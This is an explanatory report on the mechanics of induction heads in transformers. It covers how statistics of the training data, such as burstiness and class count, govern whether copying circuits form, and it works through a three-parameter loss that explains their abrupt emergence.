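# How Training-Data Statistics Trigger the Formation of Induction Heads

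## Induction heads and the data statistics under study

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. It continues a pattern by copying. If "A B" has occurred in a text and A appears again, the induction head raises the probability the model gives to B coming next. A and B can be anything, from a first name and surname to two random symbols that never appeared together in the training data. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described these heads after analyzing some very small transformers. A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that they might account for most of the in-context learning in language models of any size. In-context learning means predicting from information in the input sequence without changing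 the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Induction heads tend to form abruptly, sometimes after a long period of training, and on some data they never form. Whether and when they form seems to depend largely on simple statistics of the training data, such as how often items repeat within a sequence and how many distinct items there are.

### The circuit on "A B C A"

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it predicts the next one. Each position has a vector, a long list of numbers, that starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer then adds its output to the vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It has many more dimensions than it needs to encode one token's identity, so a single position can hold several pieces of information at once.

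Attention is the operation that moves information from one position to another. For a receiving position i and a supplying position j, an attention head computes a query from the vector at i and a key from the vector at j, and multiplies the two into a score s. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The sum covers position i and all earlier positions, since the model must not use later tokens. The weights add up to 1, and because of the exponential, a position that scores a few points higher than the rest gets nearly all the weight. The head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. At the end of the network, an output layer scores every candidate for the next token, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The scores that go into a softmax are called logits.

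If the pattern in the sequence "A B C A" repeats, the next token is B. The circuit predicts this token using two attention heads, one in each of two layers.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, regardless of what the tokens are. At B's position, it copies A into the residual stream, in different dimensions from those that encode B. In the same way, C's position receives a copy of B, and the final A's position receives a copy of C.

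The induction head is in the second layer. Its query at the last position encodes the current token, A. Its keys come from the copies that the previous-token head wrote, so B's key encodes A, C's key encodes B, and the key at the last position encodes C. Only B's key matches the query. Elhage and colleagues identify this one-token shift of the keys as the central trick, because it makes a search for A find the token that came after A.

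The head then copies the identity of B into the residual stream at the last position, and the output layer converts it into a higher logit for B. The copy of A stored at B's position only determines where the head attends, while a separate set of weights determines what the head copies. The two heads together make up the induction circuit.

Real networks match this picture closely but not exactly. In a replication included in the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, replaced the attention patterns of trained heads with idealized ones. He measured the effect on loss, the penalty for poor predictions that training tries to reduce. Perfect attention to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase in loss that deleting the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, exact matching on one token, with the first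 token of the text as a fallback, avoided about 65% of the corresponding increase, and matching on two tokens in a row added another 10%. Trained induction heads therefore also do some fuzzier matching.

One ordinary attention layer cannot perform induction. An attention score depends on the vectors at two positions, and in the first layer those vectors encode only the tokens and their positions. The vector at B's position does not encode that A came before it, so the final A cannot find B by matching on the preceding token.

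A single layer works more like table lookup. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only models, which leave out the layers that process each position separately. They showed that a one-layer model stores statistics on which token tends to follow which and on "skip-trigrams", patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier A changes the chance of C after B. With skip-trigrams, a head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay". One-layer models do copy from their context, and 10 of the 12 heads in the model the researchers examined did so to a significant degree. But those heads can copy a token only to places where the training data made it a plausible continuation. The induction circuit does not have this restriction, which is why it also works on random tokens.

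### Abrupt formation in language models

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, ranging from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Because reading a circuit off the weights is impractical at that size, they identified induction heads by behavior, using a prefix-matching score. They gave each model a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times, although two copies are enough for the test. The score is the average attention a head pays, from each repeated token, to the tokens that followed that token's earlier occurrences. They averaged it across ten such sequences. A score near 1 means that the head attends almost entirely to those tokens. They also required the head to copy, meaning that it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

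High-scoring heads appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer. In the large models this happened roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, only 1 to 2% of the way through, and in the small ones somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. In-context learning jumped in the same window. As a rough measure of it, Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 500th token of a text from the loss on the 50th. This gap rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and stayed there for the rest of training, in small and large models alike. The loss curve has a visible bump at that point, where the loss briefly falls faster. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

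The models' predictions changed as they would if the models were copying earlier text. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the recurring name "Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

All of this could still be coincidence in time, and so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at a position with the key one place earlier:

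$$k'_j = g\,k_j + (1-g)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own fraction g, between 0 and 1, which sets the blend. The blended key carries information about the preceding token, which the previous-token head would otherwise have to provide. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning shifted together. The earlier change in two-layer models also suggests that ordinary models spend part of the time before the change forming the first-layer head.

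It is less certain how much of in-context learning induction heads explain in large models. In small attention-only models, deleting the heads removed nearly all of it. Olsson and colleagues did not run these deletions on their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each. They acknowledged that a broader change, such as the layers starting to work together, might have caused the jumps in both induction heads and in-context learning.

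Their experiments could not show much about the role of the data, because the models in each series read the same tokens in the same order. The one exception was that they retrained the small models on a corpus of only books, and they saw the same abrupt change. In a comment printed with the paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported that models easily learn induction on synthetic data with contexts only four tokens long. He suspected that the context length induction requires depends on the dataset, and in particular on how useful induction is for predicting it.

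### Four statistics

That idea is hard to test on natural text, because nobody can change one statistic without changing others. Most experiments therefore use artificial sequences of item-label pairs. A sequence contains N pairs and ends with a query, an item whose label the model must supply. For example, if the items are animals and the labels are numbers, a sequence could be "fox 3, owl 8, fox", and the correct answer would be 3. This is the "A B … A" pattern again, with the item as A and the label as B.

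A model can arrive at that 3 in two ways. It can find the earlier fox in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning. If foxes have carried the label 3 throughout training, it can also store the pair in its weights and ignore the context, which is in-weights learning. The training loss does not distinguish the two as long as both give the right answer. To separate them, an experimenter gives the trained model "fox 5, owl 2, fox". The model answers 5 if it uses the context and 3 if it uses its weights.

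Items belong to classes. The training data has K classes and L labels, where L can be smaller than K if classes share labels. Four properties of such data come up often.

Burstiness, B, is the number of items of one class that appear in a single sequence. In "fox 3, owl 8, fox 3, owl 8, fox", the context contains two foxes and two owls, so B is 2 and the model can find fox's label, 3, in the context. In "hen 1, owl 8, elk 5, yak 6, fox", no class repeats and the context doesn't include fox's label. Words in ordinary writing are bursty. For example, a rare surname may be missing from a thousand pages and then occur ten times on one.

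The class count K determines how often each class recurs across training. With K = 3, sequences such as "hen 1, fox 3, hen 1, owl 8, fox" keep reusing the same three animals, whose labels are easy to memorize. With K in the thousands, a sequence like "newt 412, lynx 77, newt 412, kudu 903, lynx" may be the only one containing a newt for a long time.

Within-class variation is how much items of the same class differ from each other. Without it, every fox is the same picture. With variation, the sequence becomes "fox-a 3, owl-a 8, fox-b 3, owl-b 8, fox-c", where the letters stand for different pictures. The model then has to treat fox-c as a fox before either way of answering can work.

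Zipfian frequency describes how much the classes differ in how common they are. The class of rank r occurs with probability proportional to 1/r^α. When the exponent α is 0, all classes are equally common. When it is 1, the second class is half as common as the first and the third is a third as common, so a run of items might be "fox, owl, fox, hen, fox, elk, owl, fox". Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this curve, with an exponent near 1.

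### What varying them did

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, changed these properties one after another and trained a 12-layer transformer on each version of the data. Their items came from Omniglot, which has 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence had eight image-label pairs and a query image, and in the standard setup each character kept one label throughout training. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times in the context. A second class also appeared three times, so the model could not find the answer just by choosing the most frequent label. The other sequences were drawn at random. They varied the share of bursty sequences and kept B at 3 within those sequences. They tested in-context learning on characters absent from training, using two classes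 per sequence and reassigning the labels 0 and 1 each time (chance was one half). They tested in-weights learning on characters from training, with the query's class absent from the context (chance was usually 1 in 1,600).

A larger share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. With 90% of sequences bursty, raising the class count from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, and both grew stronger with 12,800 classes, which Chan and colleagues made by rotating and mirroring the characters. In-context learning required both burstiness and many classes. Letting a character take different labels in different sequences also favored in-context learning. So did more variation within each class, which surprised the researchers because it makes the task harder, but it hampered memorization more than copying. In some runs, in-context learning appeared early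 and then declined as in-weights learning grew. No model kept both abilities when all classes were equally frequent. With a Zipfian distribution whose exponent was about 1, models could store common classes in their weights and still learn new ones in context, while steeper distributions eliminated in-context learning. Recurrent networks, an older design without attention, never rose above chance on the in-context test.

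The result from the 12,800-class data is harder to interpret than the others because some characters look the same after a rotation or a reflection. One image could therefore carry more than one label, which alone favors using the context. A larger limitation is that these experiments measure accuracy. They show that the data can push a transformer toward using its context or its weights, and the failure of the recurrent networks suggests that attention is involved, but they do not identify the circuit responsible. Identifying it requires a network small enough to analyze, and Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, obtained the same data effects in a minimal attention-only network.

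### Three strengths

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on item-label pairs and inspected its weight matrices. Apart from some noise, the matrices implemented three simple operations: attending to the previous position, attending to the token whose fetched predecessor matches the query, and outputting that token. In a simplified version of the network, a single number controls each operation. Other small models have equivalent numbers under various names, and this report uses p, m and c for all of them, in that order.

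The previous-token strength p is how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding token. The matching strength m is how strongly the second layer attends to the token whose predecessor matches the query. The output strength c is how strongly an attended label raises its own prediction.

A small calculation shows how much they depend on each other. The input is "A B C A" with a start marker in front, as is common in language models. In the first layer, the preceding position gets a score of p and all others get 0. In the second layer, a position's score is m times the amount of A that the first layer has brought to it. With p = 5 and m = 5, the last position puts about 97% of its attention on B, and any positive c then improves the prediction. With p = 0 and m still at 5, each position holds an equal mix of all tokens up to and including its own. B's position is then one third A, but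 the first A's position is one half A and so gets a higher score. B gets 18% of the attention, less than the 20% it would get if m were also zero. If c is zero, attention has no effect on the output.

Training changes weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss a little. When a circuit's parts do so little good alone, it is not obvious how such steps get started, and we should perhaps expect a long plateau during which the loss barely falls. But the calculation does not include burstiness, class count or the Zipf exponent, so it cannot explain why those statistics decide whether p, m and c ever grow. It also does not explain why they grow so suddenly when they do.

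## A two-layer network that reproduces the data effects

Reddy kept the structure of Chan and colleagues' task but simplified almost everything else, replacing the handwritten characters with random vectors and the twelve transformer layers with two attention layers.

### The task and the network

A sequence has N = 8 item-label pairs followed by the query, and the network must choose the query's label from L = 32 candidates. Each class k has a center μ_k, a vector of D = 63 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D. An item is a noisy copy of its class's center:

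$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here η is fresh noise from the same distribution, and ε sets the within-class variation. The denominator keeps the length of x close to 1. The labels are also random vectors, which Reddy drew once before training.

Two random vectors with 63 components are nearly perpendicular, so items from different classes have a dot product near 0. Items from the same class have a dot product of about 1/(1+ε²), which is 0.99 at Reddy's usual ε of 0.1 and 0.5 at ε = 1. An attention head that compares items by their dot product can therefore match two items from the same class even if that class never occurred in training.

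Another 65 dimensions encode position. Each sequence starts at a random place among them, which encourages the network to learn relative positions, such as "one token back", instead of absolute ones.

The network has two attention layers with one head each. The output at the query's position goes into a classifier with three fully connected layers, which scores the 32 labels. Reddy found that the classifier needed at least three layers for the network to be able to memorize all the classes. With a weaker classifier, a network might copy labels from the context only because it could not memorize the classes.

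In the basic version of the task, every class keeps one label and the query's class always appears in the context, so either memorizing the labels or copying them from the context can bring the loss to zero. Reddy's tests separate the two strategies much as the earlier tests did. To test in-weights learning, Reddy drew the query and the context items independently from the training classes, so with K far above 8, the context rarely contains the query's class. To test in-context learning, Reddy first used new classes with labels drawn at random from the existing 32, then used the training classes with their labels swapped.

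### What each statistic did

Reddy started from K = 1,024 equally common classes, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, and changed one value at a time, running each setting six times. More classes, more burstiness and more within-class variation each increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning, as they had in the large transformer. Reddy also trained networks with B = 0, where the query's class is in the context only by chance. These networks memorized the classes perfectly, so the network also had enough capacity to memorize in the runs where it learned to copy.

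A Zipf exponent of 1 again supported both kinds of learning, but the network memorized only the most common classes. Chan and colleagues had found the same when they tested the ten most common classes separately from the rest. Accuracy on the rare classes stayed at chance for every exponent they tried.

The last statistic is the fraction of bursty sequences. In the remaining sequences, Reddy drew all the classes at random, so the answer was usually missing from the context. Whenever the bursty fraction was below 1, the network ended up relying on memorization.

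The reason is that copying can no longer bring the loss to zero. Suppose that 10% of sequences lack the answer. On those, a network that only copies can at best spread its prediction evenly over the 32 labels, which gives a loss of ln 32, or about 3.5 nats. The average loss over all sequences is then about 0.35 nats, which only memorization can remove. Once the network has memorized every class's label, it can also solve the bursty sequences from memory, so copying can't reduce the loss any further.

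Chan and colleagues obtained in-context learning with 90% of sequences bursty, which seems to conflict with this result. But the argument is about the end of training, and a network could copy for a long time before then. In-context learning did fade in some of Chan and colleagues' runs. Reddy gives no training curves for this result, so we can't tell whether the small network also copied for a while. When every sequence was bursty, Reddy saw no fading, and suggested that larger networks might slowly memorize their training data even after they have learned to copy.

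### A race between two solutions

Reddy tested whether copying and memorizing compete for space in the network by mixing two kinds of training sequence. Some contained new classes with random labels, which the network can predict only from the context. Others often lacked the query's class, in which case the network had to rely on its weights. The loss can reach zero on this mixture only if the network learns both solutions, and it did reach zero with K = 256.

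Reddy therefore proposed that the network learns the two solutions independently, at different rates, until the loss is close to zero. Whichever it learns first removes most of the error that would have driven it to learn the other. More classes and more variation within them slow memorization because they make classification harder. More copies of the query's class in the context speed up copying because they provide more demonstrations.

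This also explains why the network learns both to memorize and to copy when the exponent is near 1. With 1,024 classes and an exponent of 1, the ten most common classes account for about 39% of all items, and the network sees them often enough to memorize them early. The other 61% come from much rarer classes, and the errors on those keep pushing the network toward copying. Once it can copy, the loss is near zero on all classes, so memorization stops before the rare classes are memorized. With an exponent of 2, the top ten would make up about 94% of items, and the remaining 6% would add too little to the loss for the network to learn to copy. When all classes are equally common, the outcome depends on whether K is large enough for the network to learn to copy before it memorizes the classes.

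Reddy offered this as one possible explanation. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) later supported it with a quantitative theory in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*.

The explanation does not require attention. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, trained other architectures on Reddy's task, including multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of ordinary layers that receive the whole sequence as one long vector. These networks also moved from memorization to in-context learning as the number of classes grew, and higher burstiness helped. Transformers made the switch with somewhat fewer classes. The data effects alone are therefore not evidence of an induction head, and evidence for one in Reddy's network has to come from inside the network. The failure of recurrent networks in the earlier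 experiments is also weaker evidence about attention than it seemed.

### First guessing, then copying

To study how copying develops, Reddy trained the network mostly on sequences of new classes with random labels, which makes copying develop faster. In one run, where these made up 80% of the training sequences and B = 1, in-context accuracy rose slowly for a long time and then jumped to 100%.

Before the jump, each token in the first layer attended evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, and the query's attention in the second layer had no clear pattern. After the jump, the network had the two heads of an induction circuit. Each token attended to its predecessor in the first layer, and the query attended to the correct label in the second.

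The slow improvement before the jump was harder to explain. Reddy suspected that the network was simply guessing one of the labels in the context. With L = 32 labels in total and N = 8 in the context, this raises accuracy from 1/L (about 3%) to 1/N (12.5%) and lowers the loss from about 3.5 to 2.1 nats.

Reddy checks this with four progress measures, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences. Two track the induction circuit: each token's attention to its predecessor in the first layer, and the query's attention to the correct label in the second. The other two track guessing: the probability that the network predicts any label from the context, and the query's total attention to the context's labels in the second layer.

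The two measures of guessing rose during the slow phase, while the two measures of the circuit rose only at the jump. When Reddy aligned the six runs at the moment each run's accuracy crossed 50%, the curves were very similar.

The guessing phase also occurs in networks without attention. All the architectures that Tong and Pehlevan tested plateaued at the loss that comes from guessing among the labels in the context, and some never got below it. When every sequence had new classes and 16 or more pairs, none of the networks learned to find the right label, although they did when the set of classes was large but fixed. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that recurring classes make the task easier to learn in stages, but they leave the question open.

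### An induction head with two parameters

Guessing comes first, so it might trigger the circuit's formation. Reddy considered three ways this could happen. Learning to predict the context's labels might make the query attend to them, and this attention might then trigger the circuit's formation. The attention to labels might trigger it without help from the predictions. Or learning to predict these labels might be enough, whatever the query attends to.

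To separate these, Reddy built a stripped-down network in which single numbers set the attention. Each token i has a fixed content x_i and a buffer h_i, which starts empty. The first layer fills the buffer with a weighted average of the tokens' contents:

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{p\,\delta_{i-1,j}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{p\,\delta_{i-1,k}}}$$

The term δ is 1 if j comes immediately before i, and 0 otherwise. When p is large, the buffer at each label therefore holds the item before it. The second layer's attention weights are

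$$b_{ij}=\frac{e^{m\,h_j\cdot x_i\,+\,r\,\Delta_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{m\,h_k\cdot x_i\,+\,r\,\Delta_{ik}}}$$

The matching strength m multiplies the overlap between the query's content and each buffer. The term Δ is 1 if i and j are an odd number of places apart. When i is the query's position, this selects the labels, so a positive r directs the query's attention toward all labels equally, whether or not they are correct. The classifier receives the query's own content, which it can use for memorization, and the average of the contents that the second layer attended to. The output strength c has no separate parameter, so the classifier has to learn that part.

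This model went through the same stages as the full network when trained the same way, although the jump came sooner, which shortened the guessing phase. Reddy then fixed r at 0, so that the query could no longer attend more to labels in general than to items. The circuit still formed with the same abrupt jump. This ruled out both explanations that depend on the query first attending to the labels.

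Learning to guess among the context's labels remained a possible trigger, because even with uniform attention, the classifier receives an average of all the tokens and can learn to detect which labels are in it. Copying did become unreliable when Reddy removed the guessing phase altogether.

With r fixed at 0, the attention layers have only the two parameters of an induction circuit, p and m. This model reproduced every data effect that Reddy had found in the full network. Perceptrons show similar effects, so the match alone doesn't establish which circuit the full network uses. It does show that an induction circuit competing with a memorizing classifier is enough to produce the effects, and the attention patterns indicate that the full network contains such a circuit. The model has an easier problem than the full network because it starts with an empty buffer for the preceding token, which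 the full network must learn to create.

### When copying is not enough

The main limit of Reddy's task is that copying solves it, while in-context learning in language models often requires more. Given "France Paris, Spain Madrid, Japan", a model should answer "Tokyo", which isn't in the context. It has to infer that the task is to name capitals, then recall Japan's capital from its weights.

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) extended Reddy's setup to cases like this. It used T = 3 tasks, each of which assigns its own random labels to the same items, so a fox might be 3 in one task, 5 in another and 9 in the third. All the pairs in a context come from one task, and the context need not include the query's class. The network must therefore memorize three tables of labels and use the context to choose between them. The setup had K = 64 classes, 32 labels and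 N = 4 pairs per context, and the network again had two single-head attention layers.

Accuracy rose in three steps, with a different circuit at each. At first, the query attended mostly to itself in both layers. The network had memorized the possible labels for each item but ignored the context, so it was right 30–40% of the time, or roughly 1/T. Next, the query began to attend to the context's labels in the first layer, and accuracy rose to about 75%. Finally, in the first layer each label attended to the item before it, in the second layer the query attended to the labels, and accuracy reached 100%.

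It is odd that labels without their items should help so much. The reason is easiest to see with two tasks in which every item has its own label. Suppose that a fox is 3 in one task and 5 in the other. If a 5 appears in the context, it belongs to some other animal, so in this task the fox must be 3. With four pairs drawn from K classes, the chance that the context contains the telltale label is

$$1-\binom{K-2}{4}\Big/\binom{K-1}{4}=\frac{4}{K-1}$$

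The network is right every time this happens and half the time otherwise, so its overall accuracy is 1/2 + 2/(K−1), or 79% with 8 classes and 56% with 32. Minegishi and colleagues trained networks with 8, 16 and 32 classes that could form only this middle circuit, and their accuracy matched the formula almost exactly.

They also restricted each network to the attention patterns of a single step. Each network leveled off at the accuracy of its step, and those that had the final pattern from the start reached 100% accuracy in one jump. The final circuit can therefore form without the intermediate ones, which an unrestricted network passes through because it learns them first.

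The middle circuit may also explain why language models often do nearly as well with random labels in their examples as with correct ones. When Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels within each context, accuracy still rose as the middle circuit formed. The circuit depends only on which labels are present, and shuffling doesn't change that. The researchers did not test whether language models rely on a similar circuit.

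Most of the data effects also appeared in the two-layer network. More within-class variation made the network skip the middle step, and at ε = 1 it formed the final circuit directly. More copies of the query's class in a quarter of the contexts tended to eliminate the first step, which relies on memory alone. With 128 or more classes, the middle step disappeared, as the formula predicts, because the labels by themselves then provide almost no information.

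The effect of the Zipf exponent is harder to reconcile with Reddy's results. A more skewed distribution made this network skip the steps that rely most on memorized pairs, whereas in Reddy's task a highly skewed distribution favored memorization over copying. The comparison is imperfect because memorization alone cannot solve the task with several tables.

When there is only one task and the query's class always appears in the context, the setup matches Reddy's, and Minegishi and colleagues reproduced the single jump and the induction head. With several tasks, the final circuit has the same first layer as the induction circuit, which attaches each item to the label after it. In the second layer, an induction head retrieves one matching label, while the multi-task circuit combines information from all the pairs.

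Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same arrangement in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, by giving it two labeled film reviews and a third to classify. Attention from the labels to their reviews was strongest in the early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was stronger in the middle and later layers. They observed this resemblance only in the attention patterns of a trained model, so it doesn't show how those patterns formed or whether the model's answers depend on them.

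The distinct steps in accuracy depended on having one head per layer. With two heads, one ended up implementing the memory-only circuit and the other the final one, and accuracy rose smoothly. But the second head's attention patterns still changed sharply, and around step 30,000 it briefly resembled the middle circuit. A circuit can therefore form abruptly even when accuracy rises smoothly.

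## Three nested logits and the abrupt drop in loss

Reddy's experiments did not explain why guessing among the context's labels should help an induction circuit form, or why the circuit then forms so fast. To explain both, Reddy wrote down a loss that depends on only three numbers, the strengths p, m and c. This loss is simple enough to trace by hand from the start of training to the abrupt drop.

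### Building the loss

A context of N pairs plus a query has 2N + 1 tokens. The query's class appears once in the context (B = 1), so exactly one label there is correct.

In the first layer, the right label's attention score is p for the item before it and 0 for every other token. With N other tokens, the item receives a share e^p/(e^p + N) of the label's attention. The actual number of other tokens ranges from 1 for the first label to 2N − 1 for the last, and Reddy uses the average, N.

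In the second layer, m multiplies the item's share, so the right label's score is

$$y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}$$

The other 2N tokens score 0. The right label receives e^y/(e^y + 2N) of the query's attention, and each other token receives 1/(e^y + 2N).

At the output, a classifier gives each of the L labels a logit based on the mix of labels that the query attended to. Reddy treats all labels as interchangeable, so one number is enough to describe the classifier: c, the amount by which an attended label raises its own logit more than it raises any other label's. The right label's lead over a wrong label from the context is c times the difference in their attention. Its lead over a label that is absent from the context is c times its own attention, since the absent label gets none:

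$$z = c\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N},\qquad z' = c\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\!\left[\,1+(N-1)\,e^{-z}+(L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right]$$

Inside the brackets, the 1 corresponds to the correct label, the second term to the N − 1 wrong labels in the context, and the third to the L − N labels absent from it. Training lowers the loss by raising z and z'. In Reddy's three nested logits, the strength p enters y through one softmax, y enters z and z' through a second, and z and z' enter the loss through a third.

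The formula leaves out the noise from items that the query also attends to in a real network, the slight overlap between random 63-component vectors, and the fluctuations from training on random batches. It also omits memorization, so the class count, the within-class variation and the Zipf exponent do not appear in it, and it can only describe how copying develops when memorization doesn't develop first.

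### A worked example

Reddy's experiments use N = 8 and L = 32. With these values and all three strengths at zero, the loss is ln 32, or 3.47, so the network does no better than choosing among all 32 labels at random.

If only c grows, attention stays uniform and each of the 17 tokens gets 1/17 of it. The right label has no lead over the other seven labels in the context (z = 0), but all eight have a lead of c/17 over the 24 absent labels. The loss in this guessing phase is ln(8 + 24e^(−c/17)), which falls towards ln 8, or 2.08, as c increases.

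At the origin, c is the only strength whose growth lowers the loss:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial c} = -\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)} = -\frac{24}{32\cdot 17}\approx -0.044$$

While c is zero, attention has no effect on the output, so the slope for m is zero. Once c is slightly positive, the slope for m is about −0.006c. The slope for p is always mN/(e^p + N) times the slope for m, so it is zero until both c and m have grown. The strengths must therefore grow in the order c, m, p. Muşat and colleagues proved that gradient descent produces the same order in their simplified network.

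Even while p is near zero, m can grow because the right label gets more attention on average than the other labels do, and correct classification mainly depends on that difference. In the earlier "A B C A" example, matching without a previous-token head moved attention away from B because other tokens had also fetched some of A. The formula leaves this out by treating the right label as the only token that fetches the item. Averaged over the eight positions the pair can occupy, the query's item makes up 17% of what the right label fetches and 5% of what the other labels fetch. This 12-point gap is close to the 11 points assumed in the formula.

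The values in the table come from following the slopes downhill from the origin in very small steps. In one unit of time, a strength with a slope of −0.044 grows by about 0.044.

| Time | c | m | p | Attention on the right label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.9% | 3.47 |
| 40 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 6.0% | 3.39 |
| 80 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 6.9% | 3.27 |
| 90 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 8.5% | 3.18 |
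| 94 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 12% | 3.02 |
| 96 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 18% | 2.70 |
| 97 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 29% | 2.18 |
| 98 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 51% | 1.18 |
| 99 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 68% | 0.55 |

The loss falls by less than 0.3 in the first 90 units of time and by more than 2.6 in the next nine. All three strengths have been growing since early on, and nothing new happens at time 90. But y must reach ln 16, or about 2.8, for the right label to get half of the query's attention. While p is zero, only a ninth of m reaches y, so m would have to be about 25. Once p is 3.3, an m of 3.6 is enough. Each strength also steepens the slope for the others. A larger c makes attention matter more to the output, a larger m makes it more useful to fetch the right item, and a larger p lets more of m through. Reddy describes the result as a gentle slope that leads to a cliff.

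The formula predicts the order of events and the suddenness of the drop better than it predicts the drop's timing. In the example, the loss drops abruptly from about 3.1, long before guessing has brought it near 2.08. Reddy's stripped-down network also dropped early, but the full network had a much longer guessing phase. The length of this phase presumably depends on how fast a real classifier learns compared with the attention layers, whereas the example gives all three strengths the same learning rate.

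### When every context shows every label

If guessing is what starts the process, removing it should cause trouble. Reddy did this by setting L = N = 8 with B = 1, so that every context contains all eight labels exactly once. There are then no absent labels to rule out. The third term of the loss disappears, the loss starts at ln 8, and the slope for c at the origin is zero like the other two. Close to the origin,

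$$\text{loss}\approx \ln 8-\frac{7}{8\cdot 9\cdot 17}\,cm \approx \ln 8 - 0.0057\,cm$$

This surface is a saddle. It is flat at the origin, falls where c and m have the same sign, and rises where their signs differ. Random initial values determine which way training goes, and progress is very slow at first. Small values of c and m take about 175 units of time to grow by a factor of 2.7, while the whole run in the table took 99.

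If c and m are both positive, they lead to the induction circuit. If both are negative, the loss also falls. The query then attends less to the right label than to the others, and attention to a label lowers its logit, so the right label's logit is lowered less than the others. This gives the right label a lead of at most a sixteenth of c's size, because its attention can only fall from 1/17 to 0. The induction circuit can make the lead almost as large as c. When Reddy simulated the formula from two points near the origin, one run reached the induction circuit and the other settled slowly into a worse solution.

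The networks behaved in the same two ways. With L = N = 8, only two of six runs of the stripped-down network learned to copy, and the other four slowly converged to a poor solution. Reddy then trained the full network with various values of N and L, six runs for each pair. It reliably learned to copy when L was larger than N, but not when they were equal. This is the best evidence for the formula because the full network has none of the formula's simplifications. The stripped-down network's two successful runs also show that a network can form the circuit without guessing first, though guessing makes success much more likely.

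So training has an easy first step when the data has more labels than appear in any one context. It doesn't take many more. With N = 8, the size of the first slope is 0.007 for 9 labels, 0.029 for 16 and 0.044 for 32, and it cannot exceed 1/17, or about 0.059. Ordinary text should be well within the favorable range, because a passage contains only a small part of a language model's vocabulary.

Burstiness helps with the same step. The formula assumes B = 1, but it is easy to extend. If each class in the context appears B times, the context shows only N/B different labels, and each of them gets B times as much attention. The size of the first slope becomes

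$$\frac{BL-N}{L(2N+1)}$$

With 32 labels, going from B = 1 to B = 2 raises it from 0.044 to 0.103. With 8 labels, the same change raises it from zero to 0.059, so the saddle at the origin disappears. Reddy attributed the effect of burstiness to the extra demonstrations in the context. The formula suggests a more specific reason: repetition makes guesses more likely to be right, so c starts growing sooner.

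Reddy calls this kind of sequence an intrinsic curriculum, in which the data contains an easy task whose solution makes a harder one learnable. Reddy suggests, as a possibility to test, that large language models acquire more complex abilities in the same way, with each simple form of in-context learning preparing the model for the next.

### Starting with a larger c

Many language models use weight tying, in which the same matrix encodes tokens at the input and scores them at the output. Reddy did not use it. With tied weights, a label that the query attends to would raise its own logit from the first training step, so c would start above zero. Reddy suggests that the slow phase might then be unnecessary.

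In the formula, a head start shortens the slow phase but doesn't remove it. If the run in the table starts with c = 5 and the other two strengths at zero, the drop comes at just under 40 units instead of about 97. The slope for m starts at a magnitude of 0.03, but m and p still have to grow from zero.

Real tied models may not get the full benefit either. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that the shared matrix ends up closer to an untied model's output matrix than to its input matrix, because gradients from the output dominate early in training. That fits the idea that the output side learns first. But they also found that tying makes the early layers' computations less effective, and an induction circuit depends on an early layer for its previous-token head. Tying could therefore speed up the growth of c but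 slow the growth of p. We don't yet know which effect matters more for induction heads.

### Is softmax to blame?

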